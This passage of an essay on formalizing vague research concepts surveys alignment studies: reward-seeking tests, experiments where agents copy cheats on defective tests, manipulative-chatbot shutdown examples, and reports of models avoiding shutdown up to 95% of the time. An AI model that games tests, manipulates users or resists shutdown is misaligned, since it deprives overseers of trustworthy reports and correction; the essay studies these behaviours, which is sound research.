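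Failing to find a translation doesn't show that a concept is absent, so Hadari and Koberda would record each comparison as present, absent or unresolved. Suppose 120 communities reach some goal, and a concept is present in 60, absent in 20 and unresolved in 40. The concept appears in 75% of the settled cases, but the true figure for all 120 could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, depending on the unresolved ones. The system making the comparisons may also overlook concepts that don't resemble its own.

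This percentage counts only communities that reached the goal, so, like a history of successes, it leaves out the ones that failed. But Hadari and Koberda also want each community to keep a record of its failed and abandoned attempts, which historians usually lack. Researchers could use those records to check how often a sign appeared in communities that never found a lasting definition.

Experimenters could also create the signs themselves, for example by giving only half the communities measure theory, or a list of awkward cases to start with. If the communities with the list reached a workable definition of some concept much more often than the others, that would be better evidence for the sign than any number of case histories. Running a thousand communities would take a great deal of computing power and energy, and Hadari and Koberda suggest starting with a few that study simple properties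 of finite graphs, which are networks of points and lines. One community would have to keep explicit notes on its examples and conjectures, another could choose whether to, and a third would mainly search for formal proofs.

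## Researchers' rules for choosing a problem

Young researchers usually ask older ones whether a problem is worth attempting. Several successful scientists have published their advice on this, and an observer could turn most of it into questions to ask about a problem before anyone succeeds at it.

### A reasonable attack

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used to ask colleagues in other fields what the important problems in their work were. A week or so later he asked which of those they were working on. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, recounts in *Research Hamming Questions* that Hamming eventually asked them why they were at Bell Laboratories if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important.

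Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. In a 1986 talk, he said time travel, teleportation and antigravity did not qualify because nobody knew how to begin, although solving them would matter enormously.

An observer could apply this rule by asking whether anyone can name a first step and a result that would count against the idea. Kleene could name both when he was λ-defining one calculable function after another, since failing to define even one would have counted against Church's proposal. Such a step is harder to name for the definition of life.

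Wentworth breaks Hamming's first question into more specific ones, such as where two models both match reality but seem to contradict each other. Such a conflict suggests that the models share a hidden false assumption. Carnot's and Joule's accounts of heat seemed to conflict in this way in 1848, two years before Clausius reconciled them. But general relativity and quantum theory have been hard to reconcile for about a century, so this kind of conflict can also remain unresolved for a long time.

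The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes him as saying that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. He thought this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on anyone's practical agenda. When able people take up a problem they had avoided, it may therefore be a sign that the problem has become soluble. But people also crowd into problems that merely look important, as in structural biology.

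In *A guide to increased creativity in research* (1990), Loehle drew Medawar's idea as a curve. The likely payoff rises with a problem's difficulty and then falls, so the best problems are of intermediate difficulty, in what he called the Medawar zone. In a simple version, difficulty d runs from 0 to 1, a solution is worth d, and the chance of finding it is 1 − d. The expected payoff is then d(1 − d), which is 0.09 for d = 0.1, 0.25 for d = 0.5 and 0.09 for d = 0.9. The curve is only a sketch, and nobody has a scale for measuring a problem's difficulty in advance.

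Loehle also suggests that a topic is probably "ripe for a creative redefinition" or a new method if it has intense debate, contradictory experiments or confused terminology, all of which anyone can see. Energy fits this pattern, because physicists had at least seven names for the conserved quantity before they defined it. But the terminology for life is just as confused, and mathematicians hardly argued about the word "procedure" before 1936.

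### Easier problems and neighboring ones

In *How to Solve It*, Polya advises readers who can't solve a problem to try a related one first, perhaps a more special, more general or analogous one. He also tells them to go back to definitions, but this doesn't help when they are stuck because a term has no definition.

His first piece of advice suggests asking whether anyone has solved a special case of the vague problem exactly. Hartley had done so for information when all messages are equally likely, and Sewall Wright for causes with linear effects. The 1954 demonstration of machine translation also solved a special case, but the systems that eventually translated well did not develop from its six rules. An observer in 1954 couldn't have known this, but could have asked whether the rules still worked with a larger vocabulary.

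A smaller problem isn't always easier. Loehle gives the example of X-ray pictures of DNA, which showed two patterns depending on how much water the sample contained. Watson and Crick worked on the structure of the whole molecule instead of trying to explain the difference, and once they had that structure, the two patterns were easy to interpret.

A commenter on *Research Hamming Questions* describes another method for fields without a settled framework, which is to attempt a task that would be easy if people understood what was going on. The aim is mainly to find out what they don't understand. Subtracting one in the λ-calculus was such a task, since it should have been easy if the λ-calculus could express every calculation.

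In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, Alon (2009) compares problems by feasibility, such as how long a project should take, and by interest, meaning how much it should add to knowledge. He crosses out any problem that is worse than another on both, such as a four-year project that would teach less than a three-year one. The choice among the rest depends on the person. A new graduate student needs something easy, while the head of a new laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into many projects. Alon does not let new members of his laboratory commit to a problem during their first three months.

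Vague problems are hard to place on this chart, because nobody can estimate how long a project will take without knowing what would count as finishing it. Alon's account of what happens once a project is under way is more useful for such problems. A researcher sets out from question A toward answer B, but the experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong, a phase Alon calls "the cloud". During this phase the researcher may notice a new problem, C, and Alon advises switching to it if it is both more interesting and more feasible than B.

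Some lasting definitions came from such a switch. Church's failed foundation for mathematics led to a definition of computability, and the dispute about polyhedra led to an exact account of holes. So researchers can ask whether work on a vague problem has turned up a related problem that is easier to state exactly. But they may choose the related problem merely because it is convenient, and alignment researchers disagree about how to avoid that mistake.

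### Three approaches to alignment

Wentworth wants definitions, which he calls *true names*, that stay correct even when a powerful system searches for ways to exploit them. He has in mind Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory made tiny, useless nails when it was rewarded for the number of nails, then huge, useless ones when planners rewarded weight instead.

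His main example of a true name comes from information theory, and a small case illustrates it. Suppose a device's secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks a radio signal Y = X². X and Y are uncorrelated, because X and XY both average 0. An engineer who checked only the correlation would call the device safe, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that X is 0.

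The engineer could find the leak by calculating the *mutual information*, the amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X. X has log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits of entropy. Two-thirds of the time Y is 1, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains; otherwise none does. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so Y reveals 1.585 − 0.667, or 0.918, bits about X. If the mutual information were zero, no analysis of Y could reveal anything about X.

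One critic objected that nobody can confirm from measurements that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins are each tossed three times, both might land heads, heads, tails, and that sample would have 0.918 bits of mutual information. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. If a measure is never more than 1 point from the true value, the option that scores highest is at most 2 points worse than the best one, because its score can be at most 1 point too high and the best option's at most 1 point too low. This is correct, but someone still has to show that the errors stay small in situations nobody has encountered.

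Wentworth expects a true name to appear in many different instances of a concept, a sign that an observer could look for early. He also expects it to have provable or measurable relations with other concepts, such as force equals mass times acceleration, but those usually come later. He concedes that competition among manufacturers produced good nails long before a mathematical theory of markets existed. He agreed with a commenter that robustness to optimization is probably not the true name of "true name".

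In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi warns against replacing a real question with a convenient one. He suggests distrusting any feeling of certainty about a definition, imagining that the definition is wrong and looking for where it fails, and building several toy models that contradict one another. He also suggests refusing to write any mathematics for a while, a remedy he learned from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. He adds that his advice is for people trained in mathematics, and that philosophers and most social scientists may need to formalize more.

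In a comment on Shimi's essay, Wentworth recommends working through at least three uses of a concept, as different from each other as possible, before settling on a definition. An observer could check this by counting the uses. Shannon would have met the standard, since his theory had to suit telegraphs, telephones and ciphers, but Turing would not have, because he was answering a single question of Hilbert's.

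Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, starts from the hardest difficulty that anyone can describe concretely. His group proposes a method, such as a way to make an AI system report what it knows, then looks for a specific story in which the method fails. By "concrete" he means that people can discuss examples and would revise their view if the examples turned out differently, even if the difficulty hasn't been stated formally.

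Wentworth objected that this assumes away what may be the hard part, finding a concrete version that is faithful to the original worry. If several strategies fail in ways that feel similar, he would try to work out what the failures have in common. He would mostly ignore new strategies that don't address that common element, even before anyone can say exactly what it is. Christiano agreed that people should generalize from a set of failures, but he thought that if a pattern is real, someone should be able to show it in a particular case.

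They disagree mainly about how much weight to give an intuition that nobody can yet illustrate. The history of computability lends some support to both views. Kleene judged Church's proposal correctly by looking for a concrete counterexample. Gödel had no counterexample, but he was right that the proposal still lacked a convincing argument. One could test an intuition like Wentworth's by asking several people to independently sort descriptions of failed strategies by cause. If they form the same groups, the resemblance is probably real.

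### When proof is cheap

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had stated in 1859.

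These results change the rules for problems that are already stated exactly. A few hours of computing now counts as a reasonable attack, even if it fails nine times in ten. A student might learn more by giving a model fifty such problems than by taking three months to choose one.

With a vague problem, it is hard to check that a formal statement matches what people meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was quick. Hadari and Koberda recount that the proof was some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. The next day, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that it proved the standard statement. They could do this because mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis means. There is no such agreement about an AI system's "goals", so nobody could certify a theorem about them in the same way.

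Hadari and Koberda argue that choosing a definition is often a substantial contribution in itself, though its value may not be obvious at first. One of their examples is David Kazhdan's property (T), a condition on groups. It looks obscure, and Kazhdan's original paper didn't fully explain its power, but mathematicians have since found consequences of it almost everywhere.

Making proofs easier to produce should still help people test definitions. About a fifth of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Halpern found his counterexample to Cox's theorem 53 years after Cox's paper, and a researcher could now ask for one the day a theorem is published. Equivalence results and uniqueness theorems may also come sooner.

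But it may make Shimi's trap worse, because anyone can now prove many theorems about an ad hoc definition in an afternoon. A long list of theorems used to be some evidence of what Carnap called fruitfulness, because it showed that skilled people had thought the definition worth years of work. Now it would be better to ask whether the theorems answer questions that people had before they saw the definition.

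In May 2026 Kumar, who writes about AI safety, predicted that by early 2027 AI would prove well-specified statements more efficiently than almost any expert. Kumar expected this well before AI could automate AI research, which would give safety researchers a period when their ability to verify AI systems grew faster than the systems' capabilities. They would mainly lack tools for writing specifications and organizations able to turn more than $100 million of computing into useful mathematics.

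The results of that autumn suggest that Kumar was right about proof, and perhaps too cautious. Commenters had mostly objected to the rest of the argument. One said that very few precise mathematical problems have solutions that would excite economists or physicists, and almost none have solutions that would help much with advanced AI. Another thought the shortage was in turning concepts into mathematics. Kumar replied that making proofs easier to produce speeds up this step too, because people can quickly find out what a definition implies. Kumar also thought that some problems, such as breaking a neural network down into understandable circuits, are much closer to an exact statement than others.

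Kumar's reply is convincing for problems that already have a candidate definition. Church and Kleene spent several years finding out what the λ-calculus could do. If proofs had taken little effort, they would have saved much of that time, but Gödel would still have lacked the argument he wanted.

### Asking people who succeeded

People wanted advice from Hamming, Medawar, Polya and Alon partly because all four had successful careers. Even if each of them had a reasonable attack before every success, this wouldn't show how often equally reasonable attacks fail.

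Medawar admitted that he twice spent two years looking for evidence for "dearly loved hypotheses" that proved groundless (Today in Science History, *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*). By his own rule, he presumably thought these problems were soluble when he took them up. He also warned that how strongly a scientist believes a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true.

Answering Wentworth's questions, one alignment researcher gave a more detailed account of trying to formalize an AI system's impact on the world. The researcher had found that penalizing a system for affecting its ability to pursue other goals worked very well in familiar situations but broke down under heavy optimization. The researcher still believed the underlying idea was philosophically right, but had basically stopped working on it. An observer would have seen a clear purpose, an exact definition and encouraging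 special cases.

Unlike human testimony, OpenAI's results include the approximate number of problems attempted, so outsiders can calculate that the model made progress on about 9% of them. But Leech and colleagues note that the company published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how the problems it made progress on differed from the other 3,600 or so.

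After the three months, Alon's students have a plan but haven't started work. Laboratories could collect better evidence from people by keeping dated copies of such plans, including the line of attack and the first special case each student expected to solve. Someone could later compare the plans for projects that succeeded with the plans for those that stayed stuck.

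## The behaviour of current AI models as a supply of examples

Early alignment theorists had few real cases to argue about because the systems that worried them did not exist. They could imagine an AI system that pursued its reward instead of its task, but two people who imagined it differently had no way to find out who was right. Researchers can now put real models in such situations thousands of times and record what the models do. These examples are most useful when they include cases where people agree on the answer but rival definitions give different answers.

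### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A *reward-seeker* is a model that optimizes for whatever it believes the grader rewards. Graders mostly reward what developers want, so a reward-seeker usually acts just like a model that pursues the intended task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simpler case of this ambiguity. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin makes it possible to tell the two behaviours apart. Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent for a language model by changing its beliefs to separate what the grader rewards from what people want.

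Changing only a model's beliefs about its grader isn't enough to show whether it is trying to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the experiment, gives the example of a model that learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python. If the model starts writing them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained the model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer another, then counted how often the model followed each preference.

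They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This comparison is fair only if early and late versions learn the content of the documents equally well.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a course, so it is weak evidence against the original result. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

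The concept of a reward-seeker may also need to be split. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have not defined the category carefully enough, and that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find some similar motives plausible too. A classic reward-seeker aims for high reward in the current episode of training. Another system could aim to remain in use, and it would act like a reward-seeker whenever high reward keeps a system in use. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where high reward makes a system more likely to be replaced.

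### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a behavior, cheating to pass an automated check, rather than a motive. The 17 preregistered experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, which worked on programming problems with a defective test. The agents were told not to get around the test and could report the defect instead, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

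| Situation | Agents exposed to cheating | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat, or only legitimate work | 94% cheated | 4% cheated |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat or an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, with or without a cheating neighbor | 44% | 2% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything.

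One group of experiments suggests that not all of this is reward-seeking. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labeled "rejected". An agent that cared only about the grader's verdict should have avoided the rejected cheat, unless it thought the grader would miss the cheat next time. Many of the agents may have been imitating their teammates. The rejected cases therefore distinguish reward-seeking from imitation, which both predict that agents will copy a successful cheat.

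### An equation for how traits spread

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. People had mostly argued about this in words, and the researchers wanted measurements that could test those arguments.

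An equation that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a few weeks earlier shows how mathematics can describe such changes. They give each pair of a prompt and a response a score s for how much of some trait it shows. The trait level T is the average score over everything the model might produce. After one step of training, each pair has a weight ω, its new probability divided by its old one. The new trait level is therefore the old average of ωs. Since the average of ω is always 1, the change in T is the average of ωs minus the average of ω times the average of s, which is the definition of a covariance:

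ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if the responses that show it tend to become more likely, even when the grader pays no attention to the trait.

Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint. Of its answers, 40% are correct and follow the hint, 10% are correct and don't follow it, 10% are wrong and follow it, and 40% are wrong and don't follow it. The grader rewards only correctness, and one training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 56%. The share would have stayed at 50% if correctness and following the hint had been unrelated, with each of the four kinds making up 25% of answers.

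Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with multiple-choice arithmetic. During training, they varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The equation closely matched the measured change throughout training.

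The equation is true by algebra for any trait with fixed scores, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Calculating ω also required the model's probabilities after each training step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. The experiment mainly showed that a sample of responses is enough to estimate that change. Forecasting it would require a theory of which responses training will favor.

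Trait Selection Decomposition predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. To see why this might be true, suppose that training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment could be reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it could be reinforced at most 10 times. A strategy that works everywhere could be reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases.

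*Physics of RL* had already proposed the same hypothesis using a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Researchers could check a relation like this by training otherwise identical models on different numbers of environments. If Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, that might also help explain why vigji found nothing.

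Working across many environments can't be the definition of reward-seeking, however. Arithmetic is useful in many environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking.

Researchers have made more progress on the mathematics of how reward-seeking spreads than on defining it mathematically. Soubki and colleagues' equation accepts any score s, so someone still has to choose one that measures reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' test provides a candidate, the rate at which a model sides with its grader. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary for describing models is holding back alignment science, and suggests choosing concepts that fit how training works. One such concept is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through training.

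If a trait is measured inside a network and an update changes how the network represents it, the same response can have a different score afterwards. The equation then needs a second term, the average of ω times the change in s. Soubki and colleagues avoided needing this term by training only the layers after the one they measured. In general, calculating it requires recognizing the same internal feature before and after an update.

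### Features and neurons

A *feature* is supposed to be the unit of meaning inside a network, such as "cat" or "sarcasm". The obvious candidate is the neuron, which outputs one number, but researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used small networks to develop an explanation called *superposition*. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of all the neurons' outputs, and a network can hold more features than it has neurons if few of them are active at once. With two neurons, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart on a plane. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along each of the others gives −½, which the network can set to 0. All three features are then readable,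 although the first neuron contributes to all of them. If two features are active together, each reads as only ½, so the arrangement works only if this is rare.

If networks do this on a large scale, what a neuron represents depends partly on how the network happened to pack its features together. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to find the feature directions.

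Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its main examples. One was the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, where researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also thinks that many neurons that look muddled have one core function that has branched out into related ones.

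*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes the evidence from language models. In Cammarata's audit of a 32-billion-parameter model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. A more informative experiment forced layers to work with very few neurons. The neurons still seemed interpretable, whereas superposition implies that a network short of neurons will pack more unrelated concepts into each.

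*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated topics if its inputs define its meaning, but it has the single job of adding "John" if its output does.

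Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This counts against superposition, because a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. A neuron shared between cats and cars should therefore add a little of both, whichever one activates it.

These cases separate rival definitions, though not quite the ones people usually contrast. Both sides can agree that features are directions, because a neuron's output vector is a direction. They disagree about whether the network's own neurons already provide the right directions or a second network has to find them. The answer also depends on whether one judges a neuron by its inputs or its outputs, as the "John" neuron shows.

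Judgments about these cases are less certain than the judgment that a square has more dimensions than a line. Someone has to decide whether two of a neuron's functions are related, and a generous judge can connect almost any two things. Cammarata's reading of muddled neurons might then resemble monster-adjustment, in which mathematicians reinterpreted a counterexample until it fit.

"Clean" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model needs a small share of its neurons at a time or a small number of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, call neurons sparse, meaning that a model needs few of them at a time. In their test, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a model they pruned raised its prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part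 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so larger models are cleaner only when measured by share.

A practical test avoids some of these judgments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore seem to be useful units, though not necessarily the only correct ones.

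### How far the examples can be trusted

Most of these examples come from a few similar models, which learned from much the same text and may share quirks. Their agreement could mislead, as Mayer's and Holtzmann's did when both relied on the same faulty data about gases. But the models don't always agree. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the defective test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat, while other models were much more likely to copy one. A single model can also be enough to refute a definition, as a single picture frame was for polyhedra.

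General claims need a wider variety of models. Even the 23 models in the neuron study were all open. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the findings apply to the undisclosed designs of leading laboratories, but still expects at least some of the work to transfer.

Later systems may also behave differently. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Examples that depend on reading a model's reasoning may therefore go out of date quickly. Højmark and colleagues' test should last longer, because it depends only on how behavior changes when beliefs do. Old cases can also still test a definition, since any general account of reward-seeking should classify o3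 correctly. The greater danger is a definition that fits only today's models, as Euler's formula fits convex solids.

I think the most serious worry is that experimenters often build the examples they then classify. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and Højmark and colleagues wrote the documents that created the conflict between grader and user. Building the situation has a clear benefit, because it is the only way to change one label and leave everything else alone. Preregistration limits how far experimenters can adjust their analysis after seeing the results, but it can't show that the situation resembles anything outside the experiment.

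Small changes in the situation may greatly affect how a model behaves. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, so the true rate of copying in that setting is probably below 2%, but no run removed it either. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. The choice of model may explain the result just as much, given how well Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

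Incidents that nobody staged avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to cheat as well as leading others to cheat. Vaid's experiments can separate these effects because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

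Researchers could at least have other people classify their examples. They could remove the labels from transcripts of experiments and real incidents, then give the transcripts to people who disagree about what reward-seeking is. The transcripts that these people still classify the same way would be the best ones for testing a definition.

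## The signs applied to open alignment problems

The concepts of reward-seeking and features describe what a model does. Alignment researchers also want exact definitions of what a model should do, such as accept correction, and of what people need in order to supervise it.

People use the word "alignment" for several aims, so it would be a mistake to ask whether alignment as a whole is ready to be formalized. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three: reliably doing the task that developers intended, not creating or worsening harmful trends in society, and not pursuing outcomes that would end in an AI takeover. Progress toward one aim can work against another. For example, a model trained to make fewer factual mistakes is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that the same training also makes a hostile system more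 competent.

Narrower problems are easier to judge. Four of them already have formal proposals.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the problem in 2015 with an informal list of requirements. A corrigible system must tolerate or help attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and build only corrigible successors.

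A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), helps explain why this is hard. Suppose an agent expects to produce 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running, and none if someone presses its shutdown button. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Leaving the button alone gives 5 units on average and interfering gives 9. Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not about the interference itself.

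*Utility indifference* pays the agent a compensating reward when someone shuts it down. In the example, it would get 10 units either way, so it would gain nothing by interfering. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that such an agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building successors that resist shutdown.

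Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, in which an agent is unsure what a human wants. Say an action is worth 10 to the human with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. But if the human answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 once e is above 40%. An agent mistakenly certain that the action is good won't ask anyone who ever makes mistakes. Carey and Everitt report both kinds of failure.

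Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the resulting agent as neutral between trajectory lengths. It might prefer making five paperclips to making four if shutdown comes at noon in both cases, but it has no preference between shutdown at noon and shutdown at midnight. Adding one paperclip to the midnight option wouldn't make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent were indifferent. Thornley's theorem applies only to agents that prefer one shutdown time to the other, so it doesn't show that this agent will interfere with the button.

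Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how much AI systems would resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that they would resist it in a catastrophe need more support. A preference can depend on whether someone has made a request. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked.

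*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1, the weights 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, causes irreversible effects and fails at its task. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, so waiting always scores higher.

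This works for a single round, but much of the conclusion is built into the definition, which gives the largest reward for waiting. Over many rounds, the guarantee holds only if rewards are capped or the agent values each round less than half as much as the one before, and few useful agents would be that short-sighted.

### Cases that separate the definitions

Carey and Everitt define two properties that an agent could have. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

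- It shuts down whenever the human asks.
- It makes sure that the human asks whenever shutdown would be better in expectation.
- Shutting it down would not, on average, leave the human below a neutral level, so it can't make itself indispensable.

An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not the human asks.

One of their examples shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. In a version with simple numbers, half of a chatbot's users benefit from talking to it, which is worth 1, and half are harmed, which is worth −1. Shutting it down is worth 0. An honest chatbot lets users decide and obeys them. A manipulative one confuses users so that they ask for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask.

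| User | Honest chatbot | Value | Manipulative chatbot | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | User says continue, and it continues | 1 | User says stop, and it continues | 1 |
| Is harmed | User says stop, and it stops | 0 | User says continue, and it stops | 0 |

Both chatbots have an average value of 0.5, and both are shutdown aligned because they stop for the users they would harm. Only the honest one is shutdown instructable, because the manipulative one keeps going when a user tells it to stop. Most people would surely refuse to call the manipulative chatbot corrigible. But Carey and Everitt present shutdown alignment and shutdown instructability as different routes to human control, so the case doesn't refute either definition.

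A chatbot that switches itself off as soon as it starts is a harder case. If shutting down does no harm, this chatbot is shutdown instructable, because it is always off when anyone asks it to shut down, and letting it run is never worse than shutting it down. But it breaks Nayebi's rules, which penalize an agent for turning itself off.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent may seek its own shutdown. Thornley's requirements forbid an agent from trying to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops this ban, because perhaps an agent should encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI system shutdown as its goal. The system should then press the button as soon as it can break out of an inner sandbox, before it is capable enough to be dangerous. *Quantifying stability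 of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a more permissive definition, which lets an agent resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later.

Most of these separately named definitions start from the 2015 paper, and Nayebi also uses the off-switch game and a theorem by Carey and Everitt. They proved that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the human below the neutral level on average. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit are otherwise independent. For example, if an overseer approves everything, a corrigible agent will ask permission for an action worth −2, receive it and go ahead, even though shutdown would have been worth −1. Nobody seems to have proved that any two definitions of corrigibility are equivalent.

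Current models provide more cases. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the behavior in the three models they tested. It is debatable whether a model is resisting shutdown if it has been told to finish a task and given unclear instructions to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of a model's actions into a shutdown test, so there should soon be many more debatable cases like this.

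### Agency

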